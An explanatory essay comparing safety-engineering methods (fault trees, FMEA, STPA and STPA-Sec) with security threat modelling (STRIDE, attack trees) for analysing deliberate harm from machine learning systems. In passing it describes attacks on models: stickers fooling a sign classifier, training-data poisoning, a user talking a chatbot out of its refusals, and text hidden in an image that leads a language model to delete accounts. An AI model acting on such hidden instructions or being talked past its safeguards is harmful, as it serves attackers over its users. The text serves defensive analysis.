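# Safety engineering or security: how to analyse deliberate harm from machine learning systems

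## What deliberate harm means and what each framework does

Machine learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They screen photographs, spot obstacles for driverless trains, score loan applications and write text. Some people deliberately cause harm by attacking these systems, for instance by altering a violent picture just enough that a moderation filter lets it through. Others use the systems as they are to deceive and defraud.

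Engineers have long had two traditions for dealing with danger, safety engineering and security engineering. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) traces safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Security engineering deals with thieves, spies and saboteurs. Deliberate harm involving a machine learning system doesn't fit neatly into either tradition, and specialists disagree about which should handle it.

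Whether deliberate harm is treated as a safety or a security problem changes what a developer does. If safety engineers handle the problem on a driverless train, they look for states of the train in which a passenger could get hurt, such as a blinded camera or a dead sensor, and they may stop once the remaining risk is low enough to accept. In the textbook chapter *Safety*, a delivery robot counts as safe enough if its accidents are rare, and much rarer than those human operators cause. If security engineers handle the problem, they look for people who would want to stop the train and ask what those people could reach. In an example from the companion chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, a sticker on the platform may be enough to stop the train if the obstacle detector mistakes it for an obstacle every time. Security work has no similar stopping point, because an attacker whose sticker is blocked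 can look for another method.

### Three kinds of deliberate harm

An attack is a deliberate act that makes a system behave in a way its operator has forbidden. *Safety* describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers put small stickers in chosen places on a stop sign, and a traffic-sign model classified it as a speed limit sign.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to harm others, whether or not a safeguard (a refusal, a filter, an identity check) fails. For example, a fraudster misuses a writing assistant when he asks it for an affectionate letter and sends it to a lonely stranger to get their savings. The assistant is still working as its makers intended.

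The organisation that builds or runs the system can also intend the harm. For example, a lender could train a model to find people who will accept a loan they cannot repay, then sell them the loan and collect the penalties. Nobody has broken into the system, and no customer has misused it. The lender also employs the people who would normally analyse the system's safety or security.

Some cases belong to two kinds. A user who talks a chatbot out of its refusals to get text for a scam has both attacked the chatbot and misused it. A criminal who downloads a model and runs his own scam service is both user and operator. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, is harder to classify. In 2016, some users fed it material that led it to make antisemitic statements within twenty-four hours of its release. *Security and Privacy*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports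 that Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. But the users did it by talking to the bot, which was its intended use.

### Safety engineering: losses, hazards and failures

Safety engineers start from losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, such as death, theft or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A train that pulls away with its doors open is in a hazardous state even if nobody is standing near them. The distinction is useful because the developer has some control over the doors but none over where the passengers stand. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, who defines system safety as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them.

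A hazard can exist without a breakdown, and preventing breakdowns does not always make things safer. *Safety* borrows Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer even if its walls are thin. Some methods of hazard analysis begin with parts that fail, while a newer one, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), begins with inadequate control.

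Fault trees are among the older methods. The analyst puts the accident at the top of a diagram and works backwards to its causes. In *Planning for Mistakes*, the accident is a train door trapping a passenger, which can happen in two ways. In the first, the camera system misses the passenger and the pressure sensor in the door also fails. Both must happen, so an "and" gate joins them. In the second, a human operator overrides the safety systems. Either way is enough to cause the accident, so an "or" gate joins the two. The analyst then breaks the causes down further. For example, the camera system may miss the passenger because the model is wrong, the camera is broken or the light is bad.

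A cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the accident. It is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the accident. One such set is a person in the door, a defective camera and a failed pressure sensor. Designers use these sets to find where the train has little protection. They can add an event to a set, for example by installing a second pressure sensor so that both sensors have to fail. Or they can eliminate an event as a cause, for example by making the doors stay open whenever the software that reads the sensor crashes.

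Requiring more faults before an accident can happen makes it less likely, because independent faults rarely coincide. But a person who wants the door to close on somebody can cause both faults together by cutting both sensor cables.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, runs in the other direction. The analyst lists the functions of each part, asks how each could fail, and follows every failure forward to its effects. Rismani and colleagues set out the scoring. Each failure gets three numbers from 1 to 10: one for the severity of the effect, one for how likely the cause is to occur, and one for detection. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. (Their description gives 10 to the failures most likely to be detected, but the product rises with risk only if 10 marks the failures that are hardest to catch.)

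Suppose a team scores the camera system on the train door. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| How the camera system fails | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a passenger; door has no pressure sensor | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
| Misses a passenger; door has a pressure sensor | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Reports a passenger who is not there | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The phantom passenger is the more frequent failure, but the missed passenger needs fixing first, because a phantom passenger only delays the train and staff notice it quickly. A pressure sensor cuts the missed passenger's score by two thirds without any improvement to the camera model. Safety engineers like this sort of result because the door is safe even though one of its parts is unreliable.

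The occurrence column is the weakest part of the table for analysing deliberate harm. Even without an adversary, a machine learning model's mistakes are not random in the way metal fatigue is. *Planning for Mistakes* describes an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time on average but consistently misses wheelchair users. Under attack, a model with the same average can be wrong most of the time, so the occurrence rating of 4 holds only if nobody is trying to cause the failure.

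A team can also use scores like these to decide when it has reduced a risk enough. According to *Safety*, rough labels such as "unlikely" and "severe" are often enough to show which hazards are urgent and which already carry an acceptable risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats this ranking as part of a functional safety assessment, which begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment, continues through design, testing and maintenance, and ends with certification and documents that show the work was done.

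### Security: assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities

Security engineers begin their analysis with an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe the problem as an interplay of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is whatever is worth protecting, whether the model, its training data, the computers it runs on or the job it does. The adversary is a person or group that wants the harm, or something that necessarily involves it, and changes tactics when blocked. The vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can exploit. A threat model, the written statement of who might attack and what they can do, connects the three.

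Harm to the asset usually falls into three categories. *Security and Privacy* illustrates each with an image-sharing site that uses machine learning to remove depictions of violence.

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read sensitive information. An adversary might recover forbidden pictures from the moderation model's training data, including private material about someone whom other users once harassed.
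- Integrity means that only authorised people can create or change things. An adversary might hide instructions in the text of an image, so that the language model that checks it deletes user accounts.
- Availability means that the service keeps working. An adversary might flood the moderation service with uploads so that violent images stay up longer, or corrupt the training data until the model flags pictures more or less at random.

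All three headings cover harm done to the site or by breaking its rules. The fraudster with his tender letter fits none of them well, because he reads nothing secret, alters nothing and leaves the writing assistant running for everybody else.

Attackers also have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while developers have to defend against every possible attack. Many defences for machine learning therefore aim to make attacks take more effort and money. A site can limit how many queries a user may send, or withhold the model's exact confidence scores. Either measure makes finding a picture that slips past the filter slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

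Lin and colleagues illustrate why safety engineering and security use different tools with an example. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed in transit. This detects accidental changes, but an attacker, Eve, can deliberately rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

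On this basis the three authors divide the fields by intent: AI safety concerns unintended harm, and AI security concerns resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The division is clear for Alice and Bob but less clear for misuse, a word the authors use in both fields. Their safety example is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user, and their security example is an attacker who forces a chatbot past its filters to obtain malicious code. The fraudster's letter is not a safety problem by their definition, because he means harm, and it is hardly a security problem, because he attacks nothing in the system.

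### How AI research inherited the split

Research on AI safety adopted the older division early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which helped to set the field's technical agenda, covers only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean, covers up a mess instead of removing it, or tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Near the end, the paper lists security and abuse among related problems that it describes as urgent but leaves to others.

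That boundary has since blurred, mostly for attacks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts resistance to malicious attacks among the goals that AI safety shares with traditional safety engineering. The National Academies want engineers to prepare for adversarial attacks when they write a system's requirements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) goes further and includes malicious use in its idea of safety, as Lin and colleagues point out. But it describes safety engineering conventionally, as making sure that a system acts as intended even when some of its components fail. That description may not cover malicious use, since a writing assistant that produces a fraudster's letter may be acting as intended with every component working.

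Recent authors also disagree about whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it is not. They defend the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the harm or method. They contrast this with two narrower views. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, work belongs to the field to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. They read a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues as suggesting the engineering view, because it proposed a safety-engineering approach as common ground for researchers on AI ethics and AI safety.

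One of their arguments against the engineering view is that it would exclude work that everyone already counts as AI safety, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, or proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Their other argument is practical. If funders and governments listened only to engineers, they would miss useful ways of reducing harm, and companies could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring research that no engineer would do. They also conclude that AI laboratories should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

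The argument about explanation is stronger than the practical argument, which compares three imagined research communities. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, so it is no surprise that it prevents the most. A real field with such a broad name might not rank its projects that way. It is also a little odd that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2016 definition as a version of their broad view, since that definition covers only unintended behaviour.

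The Safety Conception counts work against fraud, or against the use of AI by terrorists, as part of AI safety, but it leaves open which analysis a developer should run. There are three positions on that question. The first is that deliberate harm is a loss of control like any accident, so a hazard analysis can cover it. The second is that an adversary who adapts is unlike any accident, so deliberate harm needs its own security analysis. The third is that each analysis finds things the other misses, so a developer should combine them.

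## The case for treating deliberate harm as a control failure

A nuclear power plant should produce electricity without releasing radioactivity, whether the danger comes from a stuck valve or a saboteur. The argument for analysing deliberate harm like an accident starts from this requirement. The main proponents of this argument are William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), they argue that security and safety specialists share a basic job, preventing losses, and that a new method from safety engineering could help both.

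### Losses before threats

According to Young and Leveson, security teams often work as if they were planning a battle. They work out who might attack, why and by what route, and then put barriers along that route. After a data breach, investigators can nearly always point to a barrier that would have stopped it. But choosing the right barriers in advance depends on guessing correctly about the attackers. A company that has prepared for a foreign intelligence service may assume that its defences will also stop anyone less skilled, and then a sloppy procedure lets in an amateur nobody had considered.

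Young and Leveson would reverse the order. A team first agrees which losses are unacceptable, then works out which system states could lead to them, and considers attackers only near the end. Their two main reasons are that designers control the system but have little control over attackers, and often know little about them, and that there are probably far fewer vulnerabilities than threats. They use "vulnerability" broadly, for a system state that can lead to a loss, so it is the security counterpart of a hazard. Removing a vulnerability stops every threat that depends on it, including threats nobody has identified, such as an employee with a grudge.

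A vandal, an extortionist and a dismissed engineer might each want the driverless train's doors to crush somebody, and each could try several methods. If the designers fit a door motor too weak to injure anyone, none of those methods works, and the designers don't need to identify the attackers.

The argument from numbers is weaker than the argument from control. Young and Leveson give no count of vulnerabilities or threats, and their list of vulnerabilities is short partly because it is abstract. "The doors crush a passenger" is one entry, but it has many possible causes, and the analyst must eventually consider them. She does gain a better order of work. Each detailed cause is linked to a loss that somebody cares about, so a reviewer can trace the connections and notice gaps. Young and Leveson accept that nobody can prove such a list complete.

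The argument from control has a limit too, since it applies only while the designers keep some control. A company that lets anyone download its model can't later add a safeguard to the downloaded copies.

Young and Leveson want security engineers to keep doing what they already do, but later, once the team knows what it has to protect. They also suggest, more controversially, that the intent behind a loss may not matter much for preventing it.

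### An accident model without broken parts

STPA is based on an accident model that Leveson named STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events, like a row of falling dominoes. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in their STPA handbook. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Stopping any one of these events, for example by coating the metal against corrosion, prevents the injury.

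Some losses occur even though every part of a system works as its designers intended. In one case in Washington state, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. When the ferries reached port, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Because the device was a security measure, this is the sort of conflict that Young and Leveson hope a joint analysis of safety and security would catch early.

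In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits. Controllers are responsible for keeping it there. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and it gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which is the set of rules it uses to choose commands. If a door controller's process model wrongly shows an empty doorway, the controller can close the door on someone and hurt them even though it followed its rules.

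Control includes much more than electronics here. Leveson and Thomas also count backup parts, maintenance procedures, insurance, regulation and the courts.

An analyst can also use STAMP when a saboteur cuts both sensor cables on the train door. She doesn't need to assume that the two failures are independent or estimate their probability. She asks how the door controller could end up without feedback about the doorway, and the cut cables are one of several possible causes.

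### The four steps of STPA

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. To choose the hazards, she has to draw a boundary around the system, and Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts the designers have some control over. The list of hazards should be short, usually no more than seven to ten, and describe states of the whole system, leaving broken parts for later.

Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep words such as "accidental" and "unintended" out of the description of a hazard. "The train's doors crush a person" is a good hazard by these rules, and it covers sabotage as well as a fault. Negating the hazard gives the design constraint that the doors must not crush anyone. A further constraint, in case the design fails, is that the train must detect when its doors have closed on a person and release that person.

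The second step is the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. On the train, the operating company sets rules for the control room, control-room staff can override the door controller, and the door controller drives the motor. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. An arrow means only that a command or signal can travel that way, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that anyone obeys. Analysts can sometimes spot a flaw from the diagram alone, such as a controller that has to make a decision without the feedback it needs.

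In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. For the command to close the doors, they look like this:

- Nobody gives the command when the train needs it, so the train leaves with its doors open.
- The controller gives the command when it should not, while a passenger is standing in the doorway.
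- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, for example after the train has started to move.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. The motor keeps pushing against a trapped arm, or it stops with the doors half shut.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The feedback may be wrong or missing, the controller may have a bad rule, or a designer may have misunderstood what the train needed. The analyst also looks at safe commands that have no effect, such as an order to reopen the doors when their motor is jammed. The team then turns the scenarios into requirements, tests and design changes.

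### What STPA-Sec changes

STPA-Sec changes only some vocabulary in the first three steps (an unsafe control action may become an "insecure" one). In the fourth step, the analyst looks for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

Suppose an analyst is listing the reasons the doors might close while a passenger is in the doorway. The accidental causes include a camera model that misses wheelchair users, a dirty lens and a dead pressure sensor. She lists the deliberate causes alongside them. Someone may have covered the lens, cut the sensor's cable, or planted images in the training data so that the model classifies an occupied doorway as empty. The command to close could also come from the control room, because an operator misread a screen or an intruder took over the operator's account.

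Young and Leveson describe friendly fire as a control failure. A crew that shoots at an aircraft from its own side usually believes that the aircraft is hostile. The crew gives the same order whether it has lost the feedback that would have identified the aircraft or an enemy has tricked it with false feedback.

They apply the same reasoning to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In their simplified account, the process model of the plant's automatic controller showed the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they really were. The controller therefore commanded them to spin faster when they were already at their maximum speed, which damaged them.

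In the method's terms, the loss is ruined equipment, the hazard is a centrifuge spinning faster than it can withstand, and the unsafe control action is a command to speed up when the centrifuge is already at maximum speed. An analyst could have written all of that before anyone had heard of Stuxnet, without deciding whether a broken sensor or an enemy would supply the false reading. A mechanical limit on the speed would protect the centrifuges in either case.

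Other remedies do depend on the cause. A second speed sensor on the same network would help against a broken sensor but do little against malware that can falsify both readings. So the analyst can ignore the cause of the false information while looking for the hazard, but not when choosing the safeguard.

Stuxnet is also an example chosen with hindsight. Describing a known attack as a false process model is much easier than anticipating it. In 2014, Young and Leveson were still waiting for a formal comparison of their method with red teams, specialists who attack a system to test it.

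### Applications to machine learning

Researchers have since applied STPA to several machine learning systems, mostly to look for harms to health, fairness and privacy. They used ordinary STPA, which does not tell analysts to include deliberate causes. Their studies still help test the argument, because they show how often analysts who start from losses go on to consider an attacker.

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) analyses two systems from public documents, without direct access to the systems themselves. One of them gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The first steps of the analysis exposed a mismatch that earlier researchers had needed a lot of work to find. The programmes exist to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score targets drug diversion, the illegal distribution or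 abuse of prescribed drugs. A doctor who worries about her own record may refuse to treat a patient in pain, and the patient may turn to something more dangerous from an illegal source. Nobody wants this harm and no part has broken, so the case is a good example of what STPA can find.

The other system helps police match a photograph against a database of faces. Five of its 21 hazards are things that people would normally do on purpose: evading face detection, altering the photograph that police submit, using the system without authorisation, tampering with the database, and framing somebody by attacking the matching. Jatho and colleagues link database tampering to all nine losses in their analysis, which range from wrongful convictions to the loss of privacy.

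But it is odd to list these acts as hazards, because Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system, whatever its cause, and tampering is a cause. The matching hazard would be a database with wrong entries, and the list already has mislabelled photographs and mismatched identities as separate items. Somebody on the team seems to have thought of the attackers without any step of the method leading to them. The later steps concentrate on the developers' decisions, such as how they define success. The scenario the paper describes most fully is an accident, in which an unaware witness confirms a false match and the police get a warrant for someone who merely looks like the culprit.

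*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems and uses that experience to develop a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, the second sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third makes images from text for artists planning a video.

The guideline makes several changes to suit machine learning. Analysts draw the boundary around the processes of building and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. They also allow a component to change roles. The sepsis alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. Doctors may then trust an imperfect alert too much, a hazard that an audit of the alert's accuracy would miss.

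None of the three analyses includes an attacker. The omission is most striking in the insulin study, because the system has the same structure as the Stuxnet example. A glucose monitor sends readings to a learning program, which sets the dose for a pump. Rismani and colleagues list 17 unsafe control actions for this loop, and they trace false readings to a monitor that is faulty or physically broken. An attacker who hacked the monitor could cause the same overdose, but the study includes no such scenario.

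The image study lists sexual pictures of people who have not consented among the harms it uncovered. That harm usually begins with a user who wants the picture. Yet the controllers in the analysis of the finished image service are two teams, two filters and the image model, not the user. Most of the unsafe control actions involve teams setting the filters badly or too late.

PHASE includes "misuse", but uses the word to mean a mistake. Its worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One hazard is that a judge misuses the program by entering incorrect information. The explanations are that the judge doesn't know which data the program needs, or gets no feedback on its quality. A judge who enters false information on purpose, to justify a harsher sentence, would produce the same unsafe control action, but preventing it would require a different safeguard.

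A language model can make the lists much longer. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a simple application that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They would not have expected some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area.

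Even so, nobody in their example is malicious. They designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards (poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent). They then examined one control action in detail, in which the company's data scientists change the language model or its instructions. In the scenarios, staff trust a new version too much or have too much data to deal with. A data scientist who took a bribe to favour certain local businesses could make the same change deliberately.

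The way STPA begins may explain why a longer list did not help. The analyst first identifies the system's stakeholders and what they value, then turns those values into losses. Someone who posts false trail information to lure hikers to an isolated place is not a stakeholder in that sense, since nobody wants to protect what he values. He can enter the analysis only in the fourth step, as a cause, and Hong and colleagues took only a small part of their material that far.

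### Guidance for deliberate scenarios

The main objection to STPA-Sec is that it requires analysts to add deliberate causes but gives them little help in finding any. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis*, found several limitations when they applied it to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, write that STPA guides the analyst towards the causes of a failed control loop but offers no guidance on intentional causes, which depend on what the attacker wants, what he can do and which parts of the system he can reach.

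An analyst can find many possible accidents by using the diagram. Each arrow stands for a signal that could be late, wrong or missing, and the analyst can check the arrows one at a time. This method may miss a deliberate attack, because an attacker may interfere with several signals at once, wait for the worst moment and hide the interference.

Theft of information is particularly hard to treat as a control failure. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting issues such as the confidentiality of data. Leveson and Thomas do list the loss of sensitive information among possible losses, so the analysis can start with it. The difficulty arises in the third step, because a thief who copies a database need not change any command. For example, the prescription study by Jatho and colleagues lists a leaked risk score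 as a hazard and connects it to all five of its losses. But none of the unsafe control actions in its tables for patient care and for the developers' decisions about data leads to that hazard.

Supporters of the control approach can reply that analysts only need better prompts, and that researchers have supplied them. Schmittner and colleagues added guide words for the fourth step, such as tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and deliberate congestion of a feedback path. They report that their improvements helped identify high-level security scenarios.

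Altawairqi and Maarek went further and added attackers. Their example is a cyberattack on a German steel mill, which became public in 2014. The attackers used phishing emails to get into the plant's general network, moved on to the production network and disabled the furnace's safety settings, after which nobody could stop the blast furnace. Altawairqi and Maarek first do an ordinary STPA. The furnace has to stay between 1,500 and 2,000°C, and a computer controls the hot air that heats it and the water that cools it. They find ten unsafe control actions, such as opening the hot-air valve while the water pump is closed.

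They then propose an attack-defence tree, which resembles a fault tree but has the attacker's goal at the top and countermeasures among its branches. The upper part contains only the attacker's intentions. The middle part connects each intention to a part of a control loop that the attacker could tamper with, such as a sensor or the controller, and the lowest part identifies weaknesses in particular components. A profile of the attacker, who might be a self-taught amateur or an expert who builds his own tools, narrows the tree to attacks that person could carry out.

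Adding the guide words is a very small concession to the critics, because tampered feedback is one more way for feedback to be wrong and the analyst still works round the control loop as before. Adding the attack-defence tree is a much larger one, because its upper part includes nothing from the model of the steel mill and a team can't fill it in without knowing something about attackers. Together with the profiles, the tree is a threat model, even though the analysis around it is still STPA.

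This doesn't refute Young and Leveson, who always expected to deal with threats at some point. The steel mill supports their view of the right order. The ordinary STPA would not bring up a phishing email, but the rule that hot air must never flow while the cooling water is off applies however the attackers got in. A mechanical interlock that the computer cannot override would enforce that rule against a hacker, a bribed operator or a software bug.

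The reply does undermine the idea that deliberate harm requires only a small addition to the last step. That addition includes working out who the attackers are, what they want and how they might combine several weaknesses, which is most of a security analyst's job. STPA-Sec gives the analyst a good list of events that must never happen, but she still has to supply her own knowledge of the people who would try to cause them.

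## The case for a separate security analysis

The classic argument that an adversary makes the problem different in kind is Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). It discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let a bank's computer, for example, check who is at the other end of the line. Experts kept publishing protocols with serious flaws, even though a protocol usually has only two to five messages and should be easy to get right. Other experts sometimes took more than a decade to notice the flaws.

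Anderson and Needham say that most engineers deal with "Murphy's computer", which goes wrong in ordinary ways. They compare a network controlled by an enemy to "Satan's computer", which gives answers that are wrong in subtle and harmful ways at the worst possible moment. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) takes up the phrase and distinguishes reliable software, which has to survive random faults, from secure software, which has to survive an intelligent person who keeps trying to make it fail.

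An analyst using STPA-Sec treats a broken sensor and a forged reading as two causes of the same false feedback. People who want a separate security analysis accept this, but they think what the forger does next matters more than how the forged reading is classified.

### What adversaries do that accidents don't

Adversaries look for the weakest point. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter that ran on tokens that customers bought in a shop. The designers protected the value stored on the token but not the tariff code, which set the price per unit. People could therefore make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Random damage to the tariff code could just as well have raised the price, but an attacker would deliberately choose a change that made electricity nearly free.

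Unlike parts that wear out, adversaries also learn and teach each other. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy at night, so it stored each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form and gave the machines the key. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could replace the account number on his own card with a victim's, type his own PIN and take the victim's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because the bank had not tied the PIN to the account. He taught other criminals the trick, and the fraud led to at least two trials before the bank moved to fully online checks.

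A good attack can be invisible to the people it deceives. Anderson and Needham's best example is a protocol that Needham helped design in 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends her number back with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number. Each has shown that they can read messages meant for them alone, which should prove who they are.

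In 1995 Gavin Lowe found a way round this. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her first message for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks Alice is calling. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own answer, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie. Charlie passes the number to Bob, who is now sure that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once, white against one and black against the other, and relaying their moves between them. Bob can prevent the attack simply by putting his name in his reply, but it took seventeen years for anyone to see the need for this.

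This case is hard for the control view. Young and Leveson could describe the attack as a false process model, in which Bob takes Charlie for Alice. An analyst could have written that in 1978, but it would not have helped, because the protocol was meant to prevent exactly that mistake. Everyone knew the loss and the hazard; the difficult part was finding the sequence of messages that leads to them, which required thinking like Charlie.

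Adversaries can also turn a safeguard to their own use. In another protocol, a trusted server passes temporary keys between users and stamps each key with the time, so that old keys expire. But the server puts a new time on every key it forwards. Charlie can't read the key, but he can copy the encrypted message and send it back to the server, pretending to be Bob with a key for Alice. The server stamps it with the current time and forwards it. By repeating this, Charlie can keep the key from expiring until he manages to steal Alice's or Bob's smartcard.

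The sticker on the railway platform is a similar case, since the attacker stops the train by exploiting an obstacle detector that is there to protect people. Lin and colleagues make the same point about emergency shutdown mechanisms, which need protection of their own. They add that openness also carries a risk, since the explanations that help a developer find a model's mistakes may help an attacker find them too.

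### Dividing the field by intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. In their definitions, a safe system avoids unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain, and a secure system withstands intentional attacks. A system can have either property without the other. A driverless car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a hospital's diagnostic model may be well protected against data theft but biased.

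Their example of Alice's message over a noisy line shows why they think safety and security need different tools. Her checksum for a message *m* is *S* = CRC(*m*), where CRC is a standard formula that anyone can look up. With a 32-bit checksum, a thoroughly garbled message passes Bob's test about once in four billion times.

Eve's forgery passes every time because she can use the same formula. A message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), stops her because she can't compute it without the secret key *k*.

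If Alice instead doubled the length of her checksum, she would be much better protected against noise but no better protected against Eve. So a team could keep improving a safeguard by every measure a safety engineer would use and still make no progress against an attacker.

The secret key is not always enough either. The British bank had one, but the criminal got round it by changing something the key did not protect. Before Alice chooses a tool, she needs to know what Eve wants and what Eve can change.

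Lin and colleagues define the two fields by intent, but their example supports a slightly different division, based on adaptation. Eve defeats the checksum because she can see it and respond to it, and her motives don't affect the calculation. Intent and adaptation usually go together, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

They don't claim that the two fields can ignore each other. A hijacked car can crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. A safety failure can also become a security failure, as when somebody exploits a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation. Fixing one kind of problem can also cause the other. Correcting a chatbot's harmful habit may open a new way round its safeguards, and training a model on adversarial examples may make it harder to fool but less accurate or less fair with ordinary users.

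### How to build a threat model

Security engineers have several methods for thinking systematically like Charlie. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) compared twelve in *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*. Some methods start with assets and others with attackers or risks, but an analyst can combine their main ideas into one procedure. The image-sharing site that uses machine learning to remove violent pictures is a convenient example.

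The analyst first lists the site's assets, which include the moderation model, its training pictures, the users' accounts and the site's ability to remove violent pictures quickly.

Next she describes the adversaries and what they want. One might be a group that wants its execution videos to stay online, another a competitor that wants to copy the model, and a third an employee with a grudge. She also writes down what each one knows and can do. The group can open accounts and upload pictures, but it can't see inside the model. The employee may be able to change the training data. These assumptions matter because a defence that works against an outsider may be useless against somebody who knows the model's parameters.

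Then she looks for entry points, the places where an adversary can put something into the system or take something out. Many of the methods use a data-flow diagram for this. It looks like the control structure in STPA, but its arrows stand for data instead of commands and feedback. That makes it better for finding theft, because it shows the routes by which stolen training pictures could leave the system.

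At each entry point, the analyst can work through STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. The name is an acronym for six types of threat.

| Type of threat | What the adversary does | Example on the image-sharing site |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | Uploads violent pictures from a trusted news agency's account |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | Relabels violent training pictures as harmless |
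| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Approves a forbidden picture as a moderator, then deletes the record |
| Information disclosure | Obtains secret information | Reconstructs private training pictures from the model's answers |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from working | Floods the site with uploads so that moderation falls behind |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | Hides text in a picture that makes a language model delete accounts |

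Like the four types of unsafe control action, the checklist helps the analyst consider possibilities she might not have thought of, such as the moderator who deletes the record. But it was designed for ordinary software, and the most typical attack on a machine learning model fits it badly. Someone who alters a violent picture until the filter lets it through is using his own account and changing only his own file. One could call that tampering, but an analyst who applied the table literally might miss it.

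The analyst draws an attack tree to see how an adversary might combine several steps. Shevchenko and colleagues describe the attack tree as an adaptation of the fault tree, and it has the same "and" and "or" gates. If the adversary's goal is to keep a violent picture online for a day, he could fool the model, bribe a moderator or flood the queue.

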